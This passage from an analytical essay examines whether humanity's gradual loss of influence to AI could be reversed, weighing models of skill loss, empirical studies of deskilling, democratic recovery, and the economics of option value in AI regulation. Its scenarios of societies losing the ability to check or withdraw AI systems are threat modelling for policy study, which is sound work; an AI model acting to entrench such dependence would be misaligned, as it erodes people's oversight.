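Park and colleagues argue that dependence is practically irreversible, and that a society which delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. Their own equation gives a different answer. If people stop delegating, D is 0 and the first equation becomes dH/dt = a(H + f)(1 − H). The time it takes capability to rise from H₀ to H₁ is then

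T = ln{[(H₁ + f)/(1 − H₁)] ÷ [(H₀ + f)/(1 − H₀)]} / [a(1 + f)]

If a is 0.1 a month and f is 0.01, going from no capability to 0.5 takes ln(102)/0.101, or about 46 months. The paper's shortcut, 1/(af), gives 1,000 months because it holds learning at a complete beginner's speed, while in the equation people learn faster as their skill returns.

The paper's recovery times conflict in the same way. With a = 0.05, the supplement gives about 2,000 time units for recovery from zero to 0.5, while the main text gives 77.8. The formula gives 92 units from zero and 78 from a capability of 0.01, so the main text is about right and the supplement is more than 20 times too high.

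Recovery depends on people continuing to work without the AI. If they reach a capability of 0.5 after 46 months and then get back an AI with K = 0.90, it will still be better than they are, and they will start delegating again. They would need about 67 months of practice to match it. A permanent limit on delegation would also work. At the paper's baseline rates of learning and forgetting, people who always delegate 30 percent of their tasks end up with a capability of about 0.75, even if they start with none. In this model, people stay dependent because they keep delegating, and lost skill mainly slows their recovery.

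Recovery could be much slower. Recovery time is inversely proportional to the learning rate, which nobody has measured directly for a whole society. The fit to school scores gives a learning rate of 0.013. If that is a rate per year, going from zero to 0.5 would take about 350 years, long enough that most people would consider the loss permanent.

Skill loss can also sustain itself if skills are hard to rebuild without people who still have them. *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) studies the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. Its central assumption is that an hour of practice achieves more in an organisation that still has mentors, routines and knowledge to build on. Under this assumption, once the ability falls below a critical level, people forget more than they gain from practice, and the ability keeps declining even after the AI is gone. Without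 the assumption, people recover smoothly.

Battu's illustrative figures put the critical level at 4.6 percent of full capacity if people give up AI completely, and at 29 percent if they only halve their use. If an unused ability shrinks by about 10 percent a year and the model's other rates stay in proportion, constant heavy use of AI would bring people down to 29 percent in a little over 20 years and to 4.6 percent in around 50. So even where people can't recover from falling below a critical level of skill, that level depends on how much they continue to delegate.

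If the welfare office still has one experienced caseworker, she can train new staff. Otherwise, they have to work out from manuals and old files what she would have shown them in a week. Whether they would eventually succeed is an empirical question, and the answer is probably different for claims assessment than for surgery.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, find a similar trap in a society's shared knowledge. People add to this knowledge as a by-product of working things out for themselves. If AI advice is accurate enough, and people readily make less effort when they have it, the shared knowledge eventually disappears. A summary from MIT describes a two-phase remedy, with a temporary moratorium on agentic AI to rebuild knowledge above the tipping point, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. The moratorium is needed because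 of hysteresis, which means that the cap alone would not restore the lost knowledge.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model consists of identical cohorts with no overlap between generations, and argues that including overlap would change the model's conclusions about stability. The objection is reasonable, because people who learned their trade before AI will be around for decades and can teach others. This gives a society more time than the model suggests, provided that younger people want to learn from them.

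### A threshold in government

Sahoo applies similar ideas to governments' capacity to question and change AI decisions. In the model, this capacity falls each year by 8 percent multiplied by the share of decisions that a government delegates, and by another 9 percent if officials don't use it. A government that delegates every decision and doesn't use its own capacity loses 17 percent of it a year. It has half left after about four years, a tenth after 12 and a twentieth after 16. When it passes the critical level therefore depends heavily on where that level is.

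Sahoo's simulated governments reach the threshold after 40 to 50 years with slower rates of loss, and after 8 to 12 years with faster rates. They always reach it, which Sahoo takes as evidence that the threshold is not an artefact of particular parameters. But the equation contains only losses, so capacity can only fall or stay level, and if it keeps falling it will eventually pass any level someone chooses. One of Sahoo's reform packages even leads to a recovery, although the equation has no term that could produce one.

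Sahoo's argument that visible crises crowd out efforts to rebuild lost expertise is better than the equation. As evidence, Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell by 39 percent between 2007 and 2024 and did not return to its earlier level when the economy recovered. This suggests governments can keep neglecting a function long after the original reason for cutting it has gone. The spending decline is weak evidence of a threshold, because a legislature could restore the money in its next budget, and the figures do not measure whether officials can overrule an AI system.

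### Slow erosion and a sudden trigger

An accident could also cause a society to lose its influence while it is still some way from the threshold. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken a society's resilience until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

In her scenario for 2040, fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has damaged trust in government, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Because people no longer trust what they hear, governments struggle to restore order or work together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society without the earlier damage might have repaired the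 grids and recovered.

In the tipping equation, a shock that suddenly reduces influence by 0.3 does no lasting damage when support is 0 or −0.20. When support is −0.38, the same shock pushes influence past the dividing level and into the low state, even though support has never crossed −0.385. *Setting up the physical principles of resilience* (2026) describes the same relationship in the Earth's systems and in societies: a highly resilient system tips only after a powerful shock, which in a society might be a war or a breakdown in supply chains.

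If Kasirzadeh is right, the date of the collapse depends partly on luck. Suppose a large enough shock has a 5 percent chance of occurring each year. A society that has become vulnerable has about a 60 percent chance of getting through the next ten years without one, and people might well conclude that the warnings were exaggerated. Those years would also be a good time to intervene, because raising support from −0.38 to −0.20 would increase the largest shock the society could survive from 0.11 to 0.67.

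Kasirzadeh does not estimate where the critical thresholds are and leaves dynamic models of the process to later work. Her case that a collapse would be permanent is also incomplete. Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, and she replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the Covid-19 pandemic showed. Interconnection could spread a collapse to everyone, but that does not explain why the survivors could never rebuild.

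In this scenario people lose influence because institutions break down, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect institutions to go on working without them.

### Would resistance remove the threshold?

Jedlička's complaint that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out resistance applies to Kasirzadeh as well as to Kulveit and colleagues. The missing mechanisms include organising by displaced workers and reactance, the urge people feel to win back a freedom they think someone is taking away. People whose jobs depend on the AI industry could instead form a pro-AI bloc of "AI-loyalists". Countries would also respond differently. The European Union, for instance, may absorb job losses more easily because it has stronger employment protection and social security.

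According to Jedlička, expectations alone can set off resistance, so resistance could begin before advanced AI exists and perhaps prevent it from arriving. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity".

Suppose we add resistance to the tipping equation, so that every unit of influence people lose below x = 1 provokes half a unit of extra support. The high state then lasts until r falls to about −0.64, instead of −0.385, and influence returns once r rises above about −0.36, instead of +0.385. If every lost unit provokes a full unit of support or more, the tipping point disappears and people regain their influence as the pressure eases.

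That calculation assumes resistance works equally well however much influence people have lost. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to weaken as people lose influence. If resistance stops working below x = 0, it still delays the fall, but recovery is as hard as it was without resistance because r still has to rise above +0.385. Jedlička and Kulveit's group could therefore both be right about different stages of the same decline.

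Jedlička does not estimate how strong resistance would be, and the historical examples are mixed. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, but Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. A failed uprising can also strengthen its targets. Jedlička accepts that some paths may still end in disempowerment. The criticism most weakens the idea of one smooth worldwide decline, since countries with different laws and levels of resistance would reach any thresholds at different times.

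### Skill is not influence

Park and colleagues, Huang and Vishnoi, and Battu all model skill or the capacity to adapt, but people can lose a skill without losing influence. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that dependence does not necessarily lead to disempowerment. Few patients could perform their own operations, but they can choose another surgeon, sue the hospital or vote for a government that will regulate it. A threshold in skill becomes a threshold in influence when people need the skill to check an AI system or to manage without it. For example, officials who can no longer tell whether an AI system's welfare decisions are correct will find it hard to overrule them.

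Influence can also drop sharply while everyone keeps their skills. Suppose the dockworkers' strike would cost the port's owners 100 units of money before any automation, and the workers want a concession that would cost 30. The owners have a reason to give in until machines handle 70 percent of the cargo. After that, sitting out the strike is cheaper. The change is abrupt but involves no feedback or hysteresis, so if the machines' share fell back to 69 percent, the workers would regain their bargaining power. A tipping point would require something more, such as the owners using the workers' weakness to automate the rest of the port.

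Battu proposes an experiment that could detect hysteresis in skill. Researchers would bring several teams to the same level of AI assistance, some after long periods of heavy use and some not, and then give them all unfamiliar problems. If only the current level of assistance affected the results, a model in which past use matters would be unnecessary. If past use also affected them, and retraining closed the gap, that would be evidence for the mechanism. A similar test for influence would first need an agreed way to measure it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military AI alone.

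## How reversible have comparable losses been?

Until someone runs a test like Battu's, the best guide to whether people could regain influence from AI is how they have recovered from similar losses. These include some students and doctors doing worse without AI after using it, citizens losing political rights, and societies coming to depend on harmful technologies. If losses are easier to undo early, people should recover faster or more fully from a loss they tackle within months than from one they leave for years. Few studies make that comparison, so most of the evidence is indirect.

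### Students who practised with AI

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. The researchers randomly assigned each class to practise with only their books and notes, with a GPT-4 chatbot much like ChatGPT as well, or with a tutor version of that chatbot, which was instructed to give hints and withhold the answer.

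During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor version scored 127 percent higher. On the exam, the chatbot group scored 17 percent lower than the students without AI, while the tutor group scored about the same as them. The students without AI averaged 32 points out of 100, so the chatbot group's loss was about 5 points, with a margin of error from about 1 to 10 points. Most students in the chatbot group had used it to get answers, although its answers were right only about half the time. Students in this group didn't think they had learned less.

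This result is weaker evidence about reversibility than it seems, because the students had not lost a skill. They had learned less from an hour of practice than their classmates, and another hour might have let them catch up, but nobody tested this. The exam came straight after the practice, and Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, notes that the researchers measured only short-term outcomes. Park and colleagues, whose model predicts extremely slow recovery from dependence, cite the tutor group as students who "recovered fully", but those students never fell behind.

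Even a few minutes with AI can have a similar effect. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people recruited online a series of fraction problems, let some use GPT-5, and took it away without warning for the last three. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57 percent of those three problems, compared with 74 percent for those who had worked alone. The comparison was unfair because the researchers excluded anyone who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. In a second experiment, the researchers tested everyone beforehand to avoid this problem, and the gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71 percent and the others 77 percent.

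People don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes, but the participants had missed some practice and may also have become less willing to try. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked the AI for answers skipped 13 percent of the final problems, compared with 7 percent for people who had worked alone. Those who asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. The lapse might disappear after ten more problems, but the test had only three.

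Other results are mixed. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), another randomised experiment, found no harm once participants lost access to AI, and a modest benefit for those with less education. Its follow-up questions were about the task participants had just finished, so they could draw on what the AI had helped them work out, whereas Liu and colleagues' participants had to solve new problems. An experiment by Barcaui, cited by Liu and colleagues, did find a lasting disadvantage among undergraduates who used AI for coursework.

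The most important skill for human influence is probably checking what an AI system has done. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) surveys the recent experiments and concludes that none can replace a delayed test of whether people can still check claims by themselves.

### Endoscopists before, during and after AI

Doctors who examine the bowel with a camera are a better test, because they had the skill before AI arrived. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI that highlights suspicious growths, the doctors found adenomas, which can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without AI. This is a fall of 6 percentage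 points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured the fall, so the fall doesn't show what would have happened if the doctors had stopped using AI altogether.

A Norwegian trial comes closest to supplying that evidence. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

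| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Their trial can't confirm this because they did not measure how well the doctors worked without AI during the middle phase. The doctors may have lost some skill and regained it, or never lost any.

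The trial could also have missed a real loss. Its margin of error is wide enough to include a fall of about 5 percentage points in either group, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The inexperienced doctors averaged 17 months more experience in the last phase than in the first, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a decline.

None of these studies compared doctors who had used AI for different lengths of time, so they don't show whether early losses are easier to reverse. To find out, researchers would need to measure unaided skill before and during the use of AI and several times after its removal, and compare doctors who had used it for, say, three months and three years. If the three-year group took longer to recover, that would support acting early.

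In both countries the AI only pointed out growths. The doctors still steered the camera, decided what to remove and removed it, so they kept practising most of their job, and their hospitals kept employing them. A welfare office that has let its caseworkers go has a harder problem than a hospital whose doctors are out of practice, even if skill comes back quickly.

### Democracies that broke down and came back

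Losses of political power have a longer record. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg scores countries each year on electoral democracy. Using these scores, Nord and Lindberg (2025) counted 99 periods between 1900 and 2023 in which a democracy became substantially less democratic. Democracy broke down in roughly 80 percent of them. Eleven percent ended with democracy surviving, and 46 percent ended in a "U-turn", in which democracy broke down and then returned. On average, the U-turns came within five years of the start of the decline.

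We can't tell from these figures whether early losses are easier to reverse. About four times as many recoveries came after breakdown as before it, but V-Dem counts a decline only once the index has fallen by at least 0.10, so the data leave out countries that corrected course earlier. Suppose that 100 democracies begin to slip and 60 of them correct course after a fall of 0.05. Of the other 40, 4 stop declining before breakdown and 18 recover after it. The data would cover only those 40 and would show 10 percent stopping before breakdown and 45 percent recovering after it, much like the real figures, although 64 of the 100 had stopped declining before breakdown. Nobody knows the true number of small early corrections, but the figures do show that democracies often recover after breakdown.

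The average of five years also depends partly on how recoveries are defined. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) counts a recovery as part of the same episode only if it starts within five years of the end of the decline. Such quick recoveries do not always last. Argentina had five of them between 1930 and 1974, and each time democracy or partial democracy soon gave way again. The dictatorship that took power in 1976 lasted until 1983, too long for the recovery to qualify, yet the democracy that followed has survived for more than 40 years.

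In the 98 turnarounds that Nord and colleagues found, including some that began in autocracies, the decline took 2.9 years on average. Countries then stayed near the bottom for 2.4 years and took another 3.7 to recover, so climbing back after the decline ended took about twice as long as the decline itself. In 93 percent of these cases, the country returned to roughly its earlier level or a better one. That figure excludes the other 106 completed declines, which did not turn around within the time limit.

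The best hint that speed matters comes from seven countries that recovered only partly. On average, the index fell from 0.56 to 0.14 in these countries, then rose to 0.30. Their declines lasted an average of 5.6 years, compared with 2.3 years in countries that ended up more democratic than before. This difference would fit the idea that losses become harder to reverse with time. But seven cases are very few, and a weak opposition could explain both a long decline and a poor recovery.

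Nord and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the pattern. A military coup may suspend the parliament and the courts, but if it ends soon, the same people can return to work. A government that gradually dismantles institutions, or turns them to its own purposes, leaves less to restart. Gradual disempowerment would be more like the second case. If a ministry spent ten years replacing its officials with AI, a new government could not restore it just by reopening it.

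A more serious objection is that many recoveries don't last. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, looked at countries that had gone from democracy to autocracy and back. Before 1994, about 82 percent of restored democracies kept their restored level of democracy for at least five years. Since then, nearly 90 percent have failed to do so. This test is strict, because a country can slip below its restored level and still be a democracy. But the two countries that passed it after 1994, Mali and Malawi, were no longer democracies by the sixth year.

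Bianchi and colleagues blame this partly on what the previous government leaves behind. In Poland, the Law and Justice party filled the Constitutional Tribunal with loyalists, and after the party lost power in 2023, the tribunal obstructed the new government's attempts to free the state media from political control. New leaders may also want to keep the powers they inherit. Zambia's president, Hakainde Hichilema, won in 2021 by promising to restore democracy, then became less tolerant of critics when the economy failed to improve. A party elected to take decisions back from AI could face the same temptation, because it would control systems that drafted its laws and monitored its opponents.

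Democracies mostly recovered because large numbers of people worked to restore them. Nord and Lindberg credit mass protest, united oppositions, courts and pressure from abroad, and note that would-be autocrats who failed were usually voted out. Such opposition would hurt a government much less if AI did the work of its soldiers and officials. Foreign help might also be unavailable. Many of the turnarounds in the 1940s were in European countries that Allied armies had freed from German occupation, but if people everywhere lost influence to AI, no unaffected country would be left to help.

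### Governments that live on oil

Oil states come closer to having governments that don't need their people. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government lives largely on income from a natural resource rather than on taxes. In 2001 Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in wealth. He proposed several explanations, including that oil money lets a government keep taxes low, buy support and pay for security forces.

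Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. Many oil states were autocracies before anyone found oil there, so comparing countries can make an older difference look like an effect of oil. Haber and Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not make them more autocratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil wealth has made it harder for autocracies to become democratic, but only since the 1970s, when governments took over oil industries from foreign companies and began keeping far more of the income.

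If Andersen and Ross are right, oil money does more to keep people from gaining power than to take it from people who already have it. Norway, for example, was a long-established democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it still is one, although its government also continued to tax its citizens heavily and so still relied on them for revenue. Andersen and Ross's claim would favour securing people's rights before governments stop needing their citizens, because people who lost those rights afterwards might find them much harder to win back. The evidence is too disputed to support a strong conclusion by itself.

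Even an oil state that can manage without most citizens' taxes needs the workers who produce its oil. In late 1978, Iranian oil workers went on strike and cut production sharply, which helped bring down the shah. Automated oil fields, guarded by machines, would have removed his government's dependence on those workers. The experience of rentier states may therefore understate how hard it would be to regain power from a government that ran on AI.

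### An entrenched technology that was reversed and one that was not

Societies have sometimes given up a technology long after it became entrenched. Chlorofluorocarbons came into use around 1930 as coolants for refrigerators and later spread to spray cans and foams. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Rich countries had ended nearly all production by 1996, and developing countries by 2010.

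Fossil fuels also do damage through the atmosphere, and governments agreed to tackle that problem just five years later, in the 1992 climate convention. Since then, the world's yearly carbon dioxide emissions from these fuels have risen by more than half.

The cost of replacing CFCs and fossil fuels explains the difference better than their age does, since CFCs had been in use for more than half a century when governments restricted them. Fairly few companies made CFCs, and the largest could profit from selling the substitutes. A household could replace its refrigerator when it wore out and hardly notice the change. Fossil fuels powered most of the world's electricity, transport and heating, and in 1992 the alternatives were expensive. Collingridge's point that control becomes costly as other things come to depend on a technology fits both cases, but the costs grew far more for fossil fuels.

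Governments phased out CFCs despite acting late, but acting earlier would have left less damage to the ozone layer. The chemicals remain in the air for decades, so scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition only around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

By this reasoning, how long an organisation has used AI matters less than whether it has an affordable substitute. For many tasks, the substitute is people who can still do the work. A welfare office that keeps some caseworkers handling cases themselves might be able to give up its AI system after twenty years, while one that dismisses them all could be unable to do so after two. The makers of CFCs could sell replacements, but a company that sells AI to welfare offices has no replacement to sell if those offices return to human caseworkers, so it has a strong reason to resist.

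Ozone depletion was also easier to reverse because CFCs damaged the atmosphere without reducing the power of voters, scientists and governments to ban them. When people lose influence to AI, they lose some of the power they would need to reverse the loss.

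## Is an early intervention easier to undo than a late one?

Safeguards against the loss of human influence to AI may, like the loss itself, be hard to reverse. This matters most for early safeguards, because governments adopt them when they know least. Economists have worked out the value of being able to change course, but whether governments do so depends on politics, and their record is mixed.

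### Option value

Two papers started this line of research. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered development that permanently destroys a natural area. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a motorway around Paris that would cut through public forests. Both concluded that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their average will approve irreversible projects too often, even if they don't mind taking risks. Using the average leaves out the possibility of waiting to learn more before choosing.

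Option value measures what the planners have left out. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets it out for a choice over two periods. Let A be the second-period result of going ahead and B the result of holding back. Then

option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

where E stands for the expected value. The first term is what a planner can expect who learns the facts and then picks the better course. The second is what a planner can expect who has to pick without learning anything. The difference is never negative, because a planner can always ignore new information. But it is zero if no information arrives, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, accordingly adds the chance to learn to uncertainty and irreversibility as a condition for using the concept.

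Suppose a government can hand a public function to an AI system for two periods and gain 10 in each. The system has a 30 percent chance of proving harmful in the second period. If it does, and the government can't take the function back by then, the government loses 40 instead of gaining 10.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate now, with no way back | 10 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 | 5 |
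| Wait, find out whether the system is harmful, then choose | 0.7 × 10 | 7 |
| Delegate now, with a fallback that costs 5 to restore | 10 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 | 15.5 |
| Ban delegation for good | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, when only use reveals the harm | 0 | 0 |

A planner who compares averages gets 5 for delegating now and 0 for holding back, and so delegates. The option value of waiting is 7, which is enough to reverse that decision. In the last row, waiting achieves nothing because the government faces the same gamble a period later. Delegating then would be worth 7 − 12 = −5, so the government never delegates.

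Irreversibility counts against the permanent ban as well as against delegating with no way back. Waiting is worth 7 only if the government is certain to lift its restriction once the system proves safe. If the chance of that is 50 percent, waiting is worth 3.5, which is less than delegating at once. Waiting is better only if the chance is above 71 percent. A restriction can also be too easy to lift. If the system's suppliers can get it repealed regardless of the evidence, the government gives up the first period's gain and then takes the gamble anyway, for an expected loss of 5.

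The fallback does best by a wide margin. Restoring the old procedure could cost up to 33 and still beat waiting. If restoring it costs 5 but may not work, a 19 percent chance of success is enough. These figures assume that the fallback costs nothing to maintain. If the government has to spend 5 to keep caseworkers in practice, the chance of success has to be at least about 67 percent. The fallback is itself an early intervention, and it is unusually easy to undo because the government can stop paying for it.

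### How people learn about the harm

In this example, waiting is worth 7 or nothing, depending on where the knowledge comes from. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call learning independent if information arrives without the irreversible step, and dependent if only that step produces it. Biologists can study whether a forest's plants have medical uses while the forest is still standing, but an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the Californian coast. When learning is dependent, irreversibility is no longer a reason to do nothing, and the case for starting on some scale is stronger.

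How large a trial should be depends on how likely a small one is to expose harm. Suppose the government tries the AI system in a tenth of its offices, and those offices can't go back. If the trial is certain to expose any harm, it is worth 1 + 7 − 1.2, or 6.8, almost as much as waiting for free information. But if the chance of exposing harm only equals the share of offices in the trial, a clean result from a tenth of them lowers the estimated chance of harm from 30 to 28 percent, which is too little to justify using the system in more offices. The trial would have to cover about 42 percent of offices before a clean result justified expanding it.

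Fisher and Hanemann thought that independent learning was usually the more relevant kind for environmental damage. For human influence, which kind is more relevant seems to depend on the harm. A laboratory can test whether a model obeys instructions before anybody relies on it. The Turkish experiment with mathematics students required real use, but only for four sessions. A short trial can't show whether a welfare office could still manage without AI after eight years of using it, and by the time a long trial can, the offices in it may have lost their caseworkers.

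### Learning by waiting

Economists have recently applied these ideas to AI, and their advice ranges from decades of delay to immediate adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can switch from an old technology to a new one, sector by sector. The new technology improves faster but may turn out to have harmful uses. They call the discovery of such uses a disaster. It comes at an unknown date, if at all, and some of the sectors that have switched by then can't switch back.

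In this model people learn simply by letting time pass. If μ is the estimated chance that a disaster will ever come, and λ is the rate at which one would arrive if it were coming, then for as long as nothing happens

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Acemoglu and Lensman's worked example starts with a 20 percent probability (μ) that the technology can cause a disaster. If it can, the disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without one, the estimate of μ falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. A disaster would cause harm worth between one and five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to abandon it. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, the economy should take about 40 years to adopt the new one fully.

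If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so the potential harm grows faster too. Faster growth also makes the distant future matter more, and a short delay loses only a small part of the total gain.

These dates depend heavily on the share of sectors that would be stuck. With the slower growth rate and half of the sectors stuck, the model's formula gives a date of about year 18 for the first sector to switch and about year 43 for the last. If only one sector in 20 would be stuck, the dates become year 4 and year 15. So a government that pays to keep a fallback can allow AI to spread much sooner, and it has to weigh the cost of that fallback against decades of faster growth.

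Private firms in the model switch too soon because they bear only part of the harm. A tax on using the technology could correct this, as could a rule that keeps the most dangerous sectors from using it until the risk is low enough. The best tax eventually falls to zero only if λ exceeds the rate at which the technology improves, as it does in the example (5 percent against 2.6 or 3.8 percent). If AI improves faster than people become confident that it is safe, then by the same reasoning the best tax would keep rising, and a safeguard meant to be temporary would have to stay in place.

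Two of Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions fit a gradual loss of influence badly. They treat the absence of a disaster as evidence that the technology is safe, but people can lose influence without any event they would recognise as a disaster. A society in that position would grow more confident every year and adopt AI faster. They also assume that firms give up the technology after a disaster wherever they can, because the disaster hurts them too. The owners of an automated port would not be hurt by dockworkers losing the power to strike, so they would not have that reason to rehire them.

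### Learning by doing

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) assumes that people learn about AI's harms by adopting it rather than by waiting. The model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. The harm can do damage from the start. Suppose full adoption yields a benefit of 10 per period and, if AI is harmful, does damage of 50. With no discounting, the model gives the following optimal levels of adoption in the first period.

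| Chance that AI is harmful | Nothing can be learned | Use reveals harm, AI can't be withdrawn | Use reveals harm, AI can be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100% | 71% | 100% |
| 21% | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

When a government can't withdraw AI, the prospect of learning leads it to start smaller if it is optimistic, and to adopt some AI rather than none if it is slightly pessimistic. At 30 percent, the government should adopt AI fully if it can withdraw the system and not at all if it can't. In the first case, full adoption brings an expected loss of 5 in the first period and an expected gain of 7 in the second.

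Gans argues that laboratories can identify only the direct effects of AI, not what happens once people change their behaviour in response. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of the argument by the journal Economic Policy, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), a later article for a general audience, recommends running more small experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage, instead of pausing.

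Companies may run such experiments for their own reasons. Tewari's *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models how firms adopt AI. In the model, rapid progress can make it sensible to delay full deployment, because a system installed today may capture little of the next improvement, and a pilot is better than waiting only if what the firm learns is worth more than the pilot costs. But the firm would learn about its own profits, and it has little reason to measure what its staff or customers lose.

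The right-hand column of the table assumes that a government can withdraw AI fully, at no cost, as soon as it discovers the harm. Little of the evidence on dependence supports this assumption for an organisation that has let its staff go. Gans proposes public funding for alternative AI designs, which is a partial remedy, because by the time a harm appears, the dominant design may have advanced so far that nobody can switch to a safer one. Keeping human caseworkers would preserve an alternative in the same way. The argument for adopting AI quickly to learn about it therefore depends on having good arrangements for giving it up.

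### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for people to learn about a technology both as its scale increases and as time passes. Some side effects appear only after it has been widely used for long enough, and loss of skill is probably one of these. A firm decides how far to scale the technology, and it may know more than the regulator. It may also gain more than society does if things go well, or suffer less if they go badly.

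The regulator could use taxes, fixed caps or many other rules. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm knows and however its interests differ from society's within the assumed bounds. The limit caps the scale of the technology in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself with its current information, and revises it as it learns more. A firm that stays under the cap pays nothing.

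No rule can guarantee a better outcome than the regulator would get by running the technology itself, because the firm may know no more than the regulator does. The speed limit guarantees an outcome at least that good. A firm that stays below the limit has learned something worrying or wants to be able to stop later. Society gains from this restraint because it has at least as much to lose from a harmful technology as the firm does.

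The speed limit is also time-consistent, meaning that the regulator never reaches a point where it would do better by switching to another rule. This removes one reason for governments to abandon their own safeguards. Under some other rules, a firm could hold back now in the hope that the regulator will offer better terms later. If the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that gives the best guarantee. Nobody has to repeal it if AI turns out to be safe, because the cap rises with the evidence.

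All of this assumes that the technology can stop growing but never shrink. That describes a model that anyone can download better than it describes a welfare office that still has its caseworkers. Where the technology can be withdrawn, a limit designed for the irreversible case may be stricter than necessary. The proof also requires that whatever harms society harms the firm at least slightly. Acemoglu and Lensman mention disinformation that is disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A firm in that position might hold back when the technology was good for people and push up to the limit when it wasn't, in which case the guarantee would no longer follow.

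Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be and who should set it. But they think the 2023 call for a pause on large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because people have learned a great deal from scaling since then.

### The sunk cost of a safeguard

Some safeguards cost money that nobody can recover. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) points out that environmental policy involves two opposing irreversibilities. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, which favours acting early. But a power company that installs equipment to clean its emissions can't recover the money if the pollution turns out to matter less than expected, which favours waiting.

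In Pindyck's basic model, the estimated damage from pollution changes randomly over time, and the government can pay a one-off cost to end the emissions. Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, it should act once the expected damage equals the cost. Uncertainty multiplies that threshold by γ/(γ − 1), where γ depends on the discount rate and on how much the estimates move. With a discount rate of 4 percent and estimates that typically shift by 20 percent a year in either direction, γ is 2, so the government should wait until the expected damage is twice the cost. The economist Sims notes that the sunk cost of a policy often has a larger effect than the irreversible damage.

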